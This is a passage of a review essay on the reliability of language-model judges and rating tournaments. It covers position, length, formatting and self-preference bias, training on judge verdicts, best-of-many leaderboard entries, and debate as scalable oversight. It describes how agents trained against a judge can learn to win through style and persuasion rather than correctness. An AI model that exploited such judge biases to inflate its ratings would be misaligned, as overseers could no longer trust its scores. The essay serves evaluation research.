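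### Position

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which is better, so a judge whose preference changes with the order must be wrong at least once. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used this to test four model judges on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of the pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, whether that summary came first or last. The researchers suspect that judges rely on position when they can't tell which summary is better.

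Bailey randomises the order of each pair, which makes every order-dependent verdict random and pulls win rates towards 50%. If the other verdicts are right, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58% when 24% of verdicts depend on the order, and as 55% when 53% do. Judging every pair in both orders identifies the order-dependent verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that, for stronger judges, using both orders reduced the effects of position by 17% to 44% compared with random order.

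Letting the judge declare a tie, with no other change, increased the number of order-dependent verdicts in six of the eight combinations that Zarei and colleagues tested, partly because judges often declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Allowing ties worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion. Order-dependent verdicts then fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion with neither the analysis nor the tie option. But the judges named the same winner in both orders only 9% to 29% of the time, and they declared a tie in both orders for more than half the pairs. A tournament run this way would need many more comparisons to collect the same number of decisive results.

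*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that position bias is now negligible, which seems to contradict these results. But Soumik measured it by showing the judges two identical answers and allowing a tie. A judge may recognise identical texts and still choose by position when the texts differ and neither is clearly better.

Newer judges also differ in how much presentation order affects their verdicts. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, and on 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 pairs, choosing whichever summary came second on 68 and whichever came first on 38.

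The order of the items in a rubric can also affect which answer a judge prefers. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing that order changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even with the least biased judge. Swapping the two answers doesn't remove this effect, because the rubric items stay in the same order.

### Length and formatting

In the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. This doesn't prove bias, since a longer summary can contain more. The researchers then required every summary to be a tenth of its article's length, give or take 10%. When asked for a word count, one model met the limit in only 7% of its first drafts, so a program counted the words and sent drafts back until they fit. The longer summary then won 57% of the time. The winner was now only about one word longer on average,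 so the remaining preference is probably for something associated with length, such as the model that wrote the summary.

Bailey's agents also had a length limit, but 200 to 400 words still allows one answer to be twice as long as another.

Soumik separated length from content by pairing 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Soumik measured formatting bias the same way, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points.

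| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges did respond to content. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Formatting had the largest effect on most judges, and people don't seem to prefer markdown as strongly. Two people who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

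The simplest remedy is to convert every answer to plain text before judging. Asking the judge to reason step by step also helped, but only reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60. GPT-4o was close to neutral on both length and formatting. This is mildly encouraging for Bailey's tournament because GPT-4.1 is GPT-4o's successor, but Soumik didn't test GPT-4.1, and models from the same company can differ.

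### Confident prose

Collins and colleagues built altered physics agents whose answers were fluent and detailed but mostly wrong. A judge who can't check the physics may take the tone as evidence of knowledge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on confidently worded answers. In English, 96% of GPT-4o's answers expressed moderate or strong certainty, whereas in Japanese most of its expressions of certainty were weak.

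There is less evidence on how much tone changes pairwise verdicts than on how much length does. An evaluator could measure the effect of tone as Soumik measured that of formatting, by having a judge compare a confident and a cautious version of the same answer. Chen, Chiang and colleagues study a related question statistically in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They noticed that recent models on Chatbot Arena sounded more emotionally expressive, so they added emoji counts and sentiment to the site's correction for style.

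Rewriting all answers in the same tone before judging would remove the effect, but it could also remove evidence of expertise, because experts know which of their claims are uncertain. An answer that is confident about the right things is better than one that hedges everything.

### Answers from the judge's own family

Self-preference is harder to measure because a model may rate its own answers highly for good reason. A common solution is to compare the judge with outsiders. If *w*<sub>own</sub> is the win rate that a judge gives its own family, and *w*<sub>others</sub> is the average win rate that judges from other families give the same answers, then

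self-preference = *w*<sub>own</sub> − *w*<sub>others</sub>

If the family's answers really are better, both numbers rise and the difference stays the same. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found differences of +3.8 percentage points for a Gemma judge, +2.6 for a Llama judge and −2.8 for a Qwen judge. *UDA* (2025) reports far larger differences on difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users, where judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) controlled for quality with both human scores and outside judges, and found no family preference in any of the three families it tested.

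Hiding the models' names does little to stop judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical judges did so slightly more when the names were hidden. A better remedy is to use judges from model families that have no agent in the pool, but this does not remove preferences that the families share. Soumik found that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta strongly preferred markdown.

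Family preference matters most for Bailey's third tournament, where o4-mini agents faced Qwen3 agents and the judge, GPT-4.1, came from the same company as o4-mini. The published abilities imply that the o4-mini baseline would win 58% of decisive comparisons with the best Qwen3 agent, and a family preference of eight percentage points would be enough to produce that lead. But the conclusions largely held with Qwen3-30b as judge, whose family preference should favor the Qwen3 agents.

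### Taking style out of the rating

An evaluator who can't make the answers alike can try to correct for the differences afterwards. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for Chatbot Arena, where people had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The method extends the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(*P*(A wins) / *P*(B wins)) = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

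Each *x* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each β (beta) is the weight voters give it. Arena began with four style features: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Fitting the model estimates the weights and abilities together, and the abilities then describe how the agents would compare if their answers had the same style.

Suppose A writes 380 words and B writes 240. If we measure the difference as a fraction of the total, *x* = 140/620, or about 0.23. If β is 1.5, length adds 0.34 to A's log-odds of winning. If A's ability is also 0.2 higher than B's, A should win 63% of the time, compared with 55% if the answers were equally long. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would attribute the whole advantage to ability.

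The estimate depends on each agent's answers varying in length. If every agent always wrote at its own fixed length, we couldn't tell from the data whether one won because its answers were longer or because they were better. LMSYS found that the correction changed the Arena's ranking, though it barely changes the order on some other leaderboards.

Controlling for style can also remove credit for expertise, because experts may write longer or better-organised answers. Suppose an agent learns through discussion to explain what happens to a village when an offset project fails. The explanation adds 60 words, and judges prefer the agent's answers because of it. Since the longer answers win, the regression gives length a positive weight, and the agent loses part of the credit for what it learned. Arena acknowledges a similar problem in its notes on sentiment control, because a positive tone may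 go along with better answers.

Some features don't have this problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, which has no bearing on the quality of a text. For length, an evaluator could estimate β from pairs like Soumik's, where the extra words add nothing, and apply that weight to the tournament. The correction would remove the reward for padding and leave most of the reward for content. Publishing the ratings with and without the correction would show readers how much the results depend on it.

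### Verdicts as a training signal

Bailey's agents never saw a verdict, so they couldn't learn which answers the judge favored. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make better-rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics, a program can check the result and assign the reward. For open-ended tasks, the reward often comes from a judge, so training also teaches the model the judge's biases.

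*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured length bias in reward models, which are trained to score answers. On school mathematics problems, a model called DeBERTa picked the correct answer over a wrong one 84% of the time when the correct answer was wordy, but only 50% when it was concise. After a correction for length, both figures were about 46%, so its apparent skill with wordy answers had come entirely from a preference for length. A newer reward model based on Llama had the opposite bias, picking the correct answer 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise. The correction raised its accuracy on wordy correct answers to 76%.

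*ArenaRL*, published by researchers at Alibaba in January 2026, uses pairwise verdicts for training because marks become less informative as a model improves. When all of a model's answers to a question are good, a judge might give them marks between 0.8 and 0.9, and the differences may be no larger than the judge's random variation. Standard training methods subtract the average mark for those answers and divide by the standard deviation, which magnifies the differences, including the noise.

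ArenaRL instead holds a small tournament among 16 attempts at the same task (eight for research reports). The model produces one attempt by always choosing the most likely next word and the others with more randomness. The judge compares each of the others with that first attempt, which gives a provisional ranking. A knockout follows in which the strongest attempts start against the weakest, so that two good ones don't meet early. Every match uses both orders. With *N* attempts the scheme takes 2*N* − 2 matches, or 30 for a group of 16, compared with 120 if all of them met. An attempt that finishes with *k* others ahead of it gets the reward

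*r* = 1 − *k* / (*N* − 1)

so the winner gets 1 and the last gets 0. In a test with groups of eight, this trained the model about as well as a full set of pairings did, with final win rates of 32.5% and 32.9%.

The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on travel planning, research reports and writing, and compared their method with two standard algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, that used marks from the same judge. The travel and research columns show win rates against reference answers from strong commercial models:

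| Training method | Travel planning | Research reports | Research tasks completed | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

The research win rates count only completed tasks, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 reports. The rise in completed tasks may be the most reliable result in the table, because checking whether a report is missing doesn't require judging its quality.

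The comparison between tournaments and marks is also confounded by what the judges read. During training, ArenaRL's judge read each attempt's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, while the judge for the other two methods read only the answer. The final evaluation of the travel and research tasks also covered reasoning and tool use, and only ArenaRL had been trained for that part.

### How much of the gain is real?

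A simple model shows what to expect when an agent learns from a biased judge. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is its quality plus the judge's taste, and the two vary independently along bell-shaped curves with variances *V*<sub>q</sub> and *V*<sub>t</sub>. If training selects answers that this judge scores higher, the share of the gain that is real quality is

*V*<sub>q</sub> / (*V*<sub>q</sub> + *V*<sub>t</sub>)

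With variances of 1 and 0.5, two thirds of the gain is real. A second judge whose taste is unrelated to the first's would report that two thirds correctly. If the judges' tastes overlap with a covariance *c*, the second judge reports a share of

(*V*<sub>q</sub> + *c*) / (*V*<sub>q</sub> + *V*<sub>t</sub>)

which is 83% when *c* is 0.25. So a gain that survives a change of judge isn't necessarily a gain in quality. Repeated training may also do worse than this model suggests, because a change of style is often easier to learn than a better argument.

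ArenaRL's published results can't show how much of the gain would remain with a different judge. Qwen3-Max was the judge during training, and the final travel and research scores are averages over Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet. An average of 41.8% could mean about 42% from each judge, or 65% from Qwen3-Max and 19% from Claude, in which case Claude's scores might show hardly any improvement. Separate scores for each judge would show whether the gain depends on Qwen3-Max.

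The researchers give two reasons to believe the gains are real. The first is that people agreed with the model judges 73.9% of the time, though an overall rate can't rule out a consistent preference for one agent's style. The second is the results from Amap, Alibaba's map service. On place searches, which have right answers, the paper reports "a 75% to 83% gain" in accuracy, probably meaning a rise from 75% to 83%. On open-ended travel requests, the "core business metric", which the paper doesn't define, rose from 69% to 80%.

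*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) used verdicts to improve an agent's instructions instead of its weights, which is closer to what Bailey's agents did. It started with ten prompts for the same model. The model answered a task using two of the prompts and debated for three rounds which answer was better, then a final model call chose the winner. Another call combined the strengths of both prompts into a new one. Over five generations, Elo ratings determined which prompts survived.

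The researchers then tested the winning prompt on tasks with known answers that the process had never used. On customer-service conversations, accuracy rose from 68.5% with a direct question to 83.7%. Accuracy was only 74.1% when a single verdict replaced the debate, so the quality of the judging made a large difference. The process found better prompts overall, but the Elo ratings were a poor guide to which prompt was best, since their correlation with accuracy was only about 0.15.

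Results with people can also differ from results with a judge. The playbook in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* won most of its judged comparisons, but the live groups that used it did no better at their tasks.

### Private entries at Chatbot Arena

A developer can also benefit from a judge's taste without any training, by entering many versions of a model and publishing the winner. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the weeks before releasing Llama 4, and that the Arena let developers choose which version's score to publish. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

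Choosing the highest score helps even when every version is identical, because luck varies. If a score has a standard error of σ, the best of *N* identical entries will on average exceed the truth by

σ × *e*<sub>*N*</sub>

where *e*<sub>*N*</sub> is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal curve. It is 0.56 for two entries, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The margins of error imply a σ of about 11 points, so the expected bonus would be 6 points for two entries and 22 for 27.

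Choosing the best of several versions raises the score more when the versions differ. Two variants of another model scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The gains were larger still in simulations, though the paper reports them as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the bias comes from picking the best of several noisy scores. LMArena also says that any developer may submit as many private versions as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. According to The Decoder, the operators think it is good if private testing helps developers satisfy millions of users.

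The operators also say that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, which is meant to stop companies from reporting their highest test score. The software developer Simon Willison found this reply disappointing and thought it skipped over the paper's argument. Collecting fresh votes for the released version and discarding the old ones would remove the part of the score that is due to luck. But the company would still have chosen the version that Arena voters like best, and whether this counts as progress depends on how well voters' taste matches quality.

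Singh and colleagues also found that the data from these comparisons went mostly to a few companies. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. (Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.) To see what such data is worth, they trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. GPT-4o judged its answers to Arena-style questions against those of Llama-3.1-8B, and a multiple-choice test called MMLU measured its general knowledge:

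| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-style questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly, so a judged score can rise sharply without any gain in knowledge. The model may still have become more useful in ways that a multiple-choice test can't detect.

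### Keeping the test separate from the training

An evaluator can keep at least one judge out of training and report its results separately. This judge should come from a different model family, since the formula above shows that a judge whose preferences overlap with the training judge's will overstate the gain. If the agent's win rate keeps rising under the training judge but stays level under the held-out judge, the agent is probably learning the training judge's preferences. Developers should not use the held-out judge to choose between versions of the agent, because that is also a form of training.

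The questions should be new as well, which an open website doesn't guarantee. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena's questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word the following month, so a company with one month's data had already seen part of the next month's test. They recommend that the site publish every version's score, not let developers withdraw scores, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

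People should also judge a random sample of the pairs without seeing the model judge's verdicts. If the model judge picks the trained agent over its earlier version 65% of the time, but people do so only 55% of the time, much of the apparent gain may come from the agent learning to suit the model judge.

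## Do ratings agree with correctness or results where these can be checked?

Bailey's questions have no agreed answers, but an evaluator can test the method by running the same kind of tournament on questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. The judge doesn't see the answer key, and the evaluator compares the final ratings with the number of questions each contestant got right. If the two rankings differ widely, there is little reason to trust the method's ratings on carbon markets. Agreement would show that the method can work, though it may not work as well for advice on offset projects.

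### Five tests with the answers hidden

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tried this with five well-known tests of language models. Where a test was multiple choice, they removed the options so that the models had to write out their answers. A small open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, then read pairs of answers and picked the one it was more confident was correct, with no option of a tie. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and counted how many pairs of models came out in the wrong order, judged by their accuracy on the test:

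| Test | Content | Questions | Models ranked | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 492 | 12 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 126 | 10 | 9% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,318 | 27 | 7% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 4,583 | 13 | 8% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 500 | 11 | 20% |

A random ranking would get about half the pairs wrong. On the first four tests, the Spearman rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9. Remeli and Hardt had left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes the task easier. But when they put these back for GSM8K, for a total of 41 models, the share of misordered pairs rose only from about 7% to 9%. Using the same verdicts, Elo recovered the true order less well than Bradley-Terry on four of the five tests.

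The SimpleQA result is the most relevant to questions that the judge can't answer, since gpt-oss-20b gets only 4.9% of that test right. When it marked each answer as correct or incorrect instead of comparing two, it put 38% of the pairs in the wrong order, nearly twice as many. That sounds like good news for tournaments with ignorant judges. Remeli and Hardt also tried four other judges, however, and their published rank correlations imply these figures for SimpleQA:

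| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Wrong order, by comparison | Wrong order, by marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 38% | 17% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Comparing answers worked better than marking them for three of the four weak judges, as Remeli and Hardt say. But the ranking from comparisons was only slightly better than random with phi-4, and not much better than that with gemma-3-27b. Marking worked with gemma-3-27b by luck, since it accepted 91% of attempted answers and the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models. So a judge that can't answer the questions may still rank the models well, but an evaluator without an answer key couldn't tell whether their judge ranked well, like gpt-oss-20b, or poorly, like phi-4.

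### How a judge can rank answers it couldn't give

A little algebra explains why a weak judge can succeed at all. Suppose only agent A is right on a share *x* of the questions, and only agent B on a share *y*. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks that one with probability *q*. On the other questions, where both are right or both are wrong, the judge tosses a coin. A's win rate is then

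*qx* + (1 − *q*)*y* + ½(1 − *x* − *y*) = ½ + (*q* − ½)(*x* − *y*)

and *x* − *y* is A's accuracy minus B's. As with random mistakes in general, the better agent stays ahead as long as *q* is above one half. If A is right on 50% of questions, B is right on 30%, and *q* is only 0.6, A wins 52% of the time. It would take about 4,900 comparisons to detect that lead reliably, but the order is right.

Real judges still have preferences when two answers are equally correct, and such pairs made up almost 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons. Suppose A is right on 52% of questions and B on 50%, with exactly one of them right on half the questions. A judge with a *q* of 0.9 that picks at random on the other half gives A 50.8% of the wins. If the same judge likes B's style and picks B in 53% of those pairs, A's share falls to 49.3% and B finishes first. A small style preference can therefore decide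 the order of similar agents, though it hardly matters when agents are very unequal.

Remeli and Hardt's pool for BBH ran from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to GPT-4o. That wide range may be why correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed their rankings. In Bailey's first two tournaments, all the agents shared a model, so any differences in accuracy were probably much smaller.

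### Repeated text as a clue

Comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong still contained information about the models' accuracy. When Remeli and Hardt ranked models using only these comparisons, they put 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% when they used every comparison. One reason these comparisons are informative is a fault they call echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps writing, repeating a phrase or inventing and answering further questions. They found echo in 98% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers on BBH and in none of GPT-4o's. A judge that penalises repetition will therefore tend to favour the more accurate model even when both answers are correct.

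To test whether repetition changes verdicts, researchers took 500 pairs of answers that had none and added it to one of the two answers. The judge here was o3, a stronger OpenAI model. It chose the first answer in 65% of the original pairs, 29% when repetition was added to the first answer, and 81% when it was added to the second. Among the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, repetition had no detectable effect, although a sample that small could have missed a moderate one.

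So part of the agreement between ratings and accuracy comes from weak models failing to stop, which may not happen in a different pool. Agents that share a capable model are unlikely to differ much in how often they fail this way. A developer could also fix the problem without making the agent more accurate, and Remeli and Hardt didn't test models optimised to win comparisons. They also note that all their tests have right answers, so the results don't show what happens on open-ended questions. Nor can ratings be used to detect shared incompetence, because one model would still come first even if every model in the pool got every question wrong.

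### Ratings inside a research system

A tournament can also rank one system's answers instead of different models. Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on the Gemini models, proposes scientific hypotheses and holds an Elo tournament among them to decide which to develop. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) checked these ratings by giving the system GPQA Diamond questions as if they were research goals. They grouped the answers into bands of 50 rating points and found that answers in higher bands were more often correct. Easy questions could produce that pattern if their answers happened to get high ratings, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, and the higher-ranked ones were again more accurate. The top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of the questions.

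They also compared two prompts for judging pairs in which only one answer was correct. With the simple prompt, the judge just compared the answers, while with the debate prompt it first simulated a debate between scientists. On 2,000 ordinary pairs, the debate prompt made no difference to accuracy with Gemini 2.0 Flash but improved it with the newer 2.5 Flash. On 1,800 pairs of highly rated answers, where mistakes are harder to spot, it improved accuracy with both models. It also nearly eliminated position bias. With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever answer came second.

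The system was less successful at scoring single hypotheses. Its reviewing agent scored ideas for correctness, and Gottweis and colleagues measured how often a correct idea scored higher than an incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 63% on GPQA. On a more open task, where the system tried to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers, it was 52%, or 60% when another agent supplied guidance based on earlier reviews.

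Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings climbed steadily the longer it worked, but this may not mean that its proposals got better. Some did succeed in the laboratory. Experts chose five existing drugs from its thirty top-ranked suggestions for a type of leukaemia, and three of them inhibited cancer cells. So did one of three more unusual drugs, which were also top candidates. Nobody tested low-rated suggestions for comparison, so these results can't show whether the rating predicts success. When experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist's average place was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if all four were equally good.

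### When the rating measures persuasion

Debate experiments offer a different test, because their Elo ratings explicitly measure how well a model persuades a judge. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the judge picks one. The researchers know which answer is correct, so they can check whether judges choose correctly more often when the debaters are more persuasive.

In an early experiment of this kind, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if the words really occurred there. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half:

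| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

They then rated 20 debaters, which were versions of four models. Each debater also got separate ratings for arguing the right answer, *E*<sub>C</sub>, and the wrong one, *E*<sub>I</sub>. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge should pick the right answer with probability

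1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>I</sub> − *E*<sub>C</sub>)/400</sup>)

so a gap of 200 points between the two ratings corresponds to an accuracy of 76%. More persuasive debaters had larger gaps, and judges who watched them were more accurate. With a single adviser, the effect was reversed, and more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

That reversal matters for tournaments such as Bailey's, where the judge reads two answers but the agents never see each other's work. Unlike debaters, they can't point out each other's mistakes, so the judge has to find any plausible error alone, much as with a single adviser.

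*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, tested debate on a wider range of questions, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and science. On tasks where only the debaters could read the source text, higher-rated debaters again led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller. Where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the judge's accuracy hardly depended on the debaters' ratings, and debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. Judges were also about as likely to believe advisers who chose to argue for the wrong answer as those who chose the right one.

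The models in these experiments are now old, but later results are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. An adviser who argued against a person's existing belief reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that a model judge may not benefit from arguments as people do.

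The experiment closest to a question about carbon policy used questions with no right answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models which side they took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, then had them debate. Debaters earned higher Elo ratings when they argued for the side they had chosen. But when a different judge, GPT-5, compared individual arguments, it rated those for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. Two reasonable ways of judging the same debaters therefore gave opposite results, and there was no answer key to show which was better. The debate judge also picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater defended it, so its own leanings probably decided many of the debates.

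A program can be very persuasive without any check on whether its claims are correct or its plans work. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a program that won 17 of 20 simulated policy debates against human-written cases, with Gemini as the judge. The judge often praised the quality and quantity of the program's evidence. A win means the judge found the program's case more convincing, but the plan could still fail if a government adopted it.

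### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas allow that further step, because someone can carry them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas by human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each was randomly assigned one idea for improving how people prompt language models. The model had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19, but the researchers weren't told who had written theirs. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

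Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas had come from. These are the average scores out of ten, before and after execution:

| Criterion | Human ideas: before | after | Model's ideas: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

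The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before anyone carried them out, but lower afterwards. The final differences are too small to be conclusive with only 43 projects. However, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every criterion, so the initial lead was misleading. Scores before execution also poorly predicted how individual projects would score later. The correlation was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about the model's ideas.

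Si and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the extra information reviewers had after the experiments. Beforehand, reviewers had to imagine the results, and one wrote of an idea, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, they could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, needed too much computing, or had never been compared with a strong alternative. Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, since reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality.

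One idea had excited reviewers because native speakers of many languages would assess the results. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and reviewers then criticised the project for lacking human judgement. Six of the model-generated ideas lost their planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

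Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the study is a poor guide to how good models' research ideas are today. But the problem it found with judging proposals doesn't depend on the model's age, because even expert reviewers overrated the ideas that read best. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) asked 20 AI researchers to compare models' proposed solutions to research problems with the solutions in recent papers. In 73.5% of the comparisons with a clear preference, the researchers picked the model's proposal as the one that would solve the problem. But the models' proposals were untested, and it would take experiments to find out whether they were really better.

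### What carries over to carbon markets

An answer to a mathematics question is right or wrong as soon as it is written, and a judge with some knowledge can often tell which. Advice on offset projects is more like a research idea, because its value depends on what happens when people follow it. Si and colleagues' results are therefore the more relevant warning for Bailey's tournament, although they concern a different subject.

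A 400-word answer on forestry policy can propose independent monitoring, a pilot project in every region and a veto for every affected village. As with the promise of native speakers, the agent doesn't have to carry out these proposals, and each could earn credit under Bailey's criteria for strategy or for fairness to the people affected. A forestry ministry would have to find the staff and money for them, and might drop the village meetings first. Dialogue among seven personas could easily teach an agent to include more such promises, because each persona has its own demands. It might also teach the agent which promises are realistic, but the judge would have trouble telling which ones are.

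The evidence from tests with hidden answers still applies to parts of a policy answer. If one agent confuses two emissions schemes and another describes them correctly, a judge who knows the field will probably prefer the correct description. Ratings should agree with correctness most when agents differ greatly in knowledge, as a large and a small model do, and less when the agents are two versions of the same model with different notes and personas.

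### Checking what can be checked

Even when a question has no verifiable answer, an evaluator can check some related things that an expert should get right. Forecasts are the nearest substitute for outcomes. Each agent could accompany its advice with probabilities for events that will be settled within a year, such as whether the price of a certain credit falls below a given level or a registry suspends a project. Suppose agent A says 70% for events that happen 70% of the time, while agent B always says 50%. The average squared error is 0.21 for A and 0.25 for B. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 165 independent events, and events in one market are rarely independent. Forecasts also can't cover the most important question, which is what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts. A good forecaster may still give bad advice, for example if it correctly predicts that a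 scheme will collapse but doesn't know how to prevent it.

Citations are quicker to check. Khan and colleagues thought their results depended on verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Bailey's judge was in a similar position, because it had to assess the evidence from the two answers alone. Software could confirm that a cited report exists and contains the quoted words, and a person could check whether it supports the claim. An agent can still mislead with accurate citations by leaving out studies that disagree. It can also avoid citation errors by citing nothing, so an evaluator should report the number of citations as well as the share that are correct.

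Many claims in an answer have no citation, but an evaluator can break the argument for them into parts and assess each one. Co-Scientist's reviewing agent lists a hypothesis's assumptions, divides them into smaller ones, assesses each separately, and then considers whether any that fail are essential to the argument. Suppose an agent recommends approving forest projects quickly because consulting villagers takes two years and loggers will have cleared much of the forest by then. An evaluator can check the length of consultations and the rate of clearing against records. Records can't settle whether saving the trees justifies overriding the villagers, but the argument fails anyway if consultation takes only three months.

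An assessor needs outside evidence for its ratings to match the facts. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewing agent ideas from papers that were already public, it rated their novelty at 6.1 out of 10 without web search and 2.4 with it. Whether an idea has been published before is a factual question, and the agent got it badly wrong when it had only the text.

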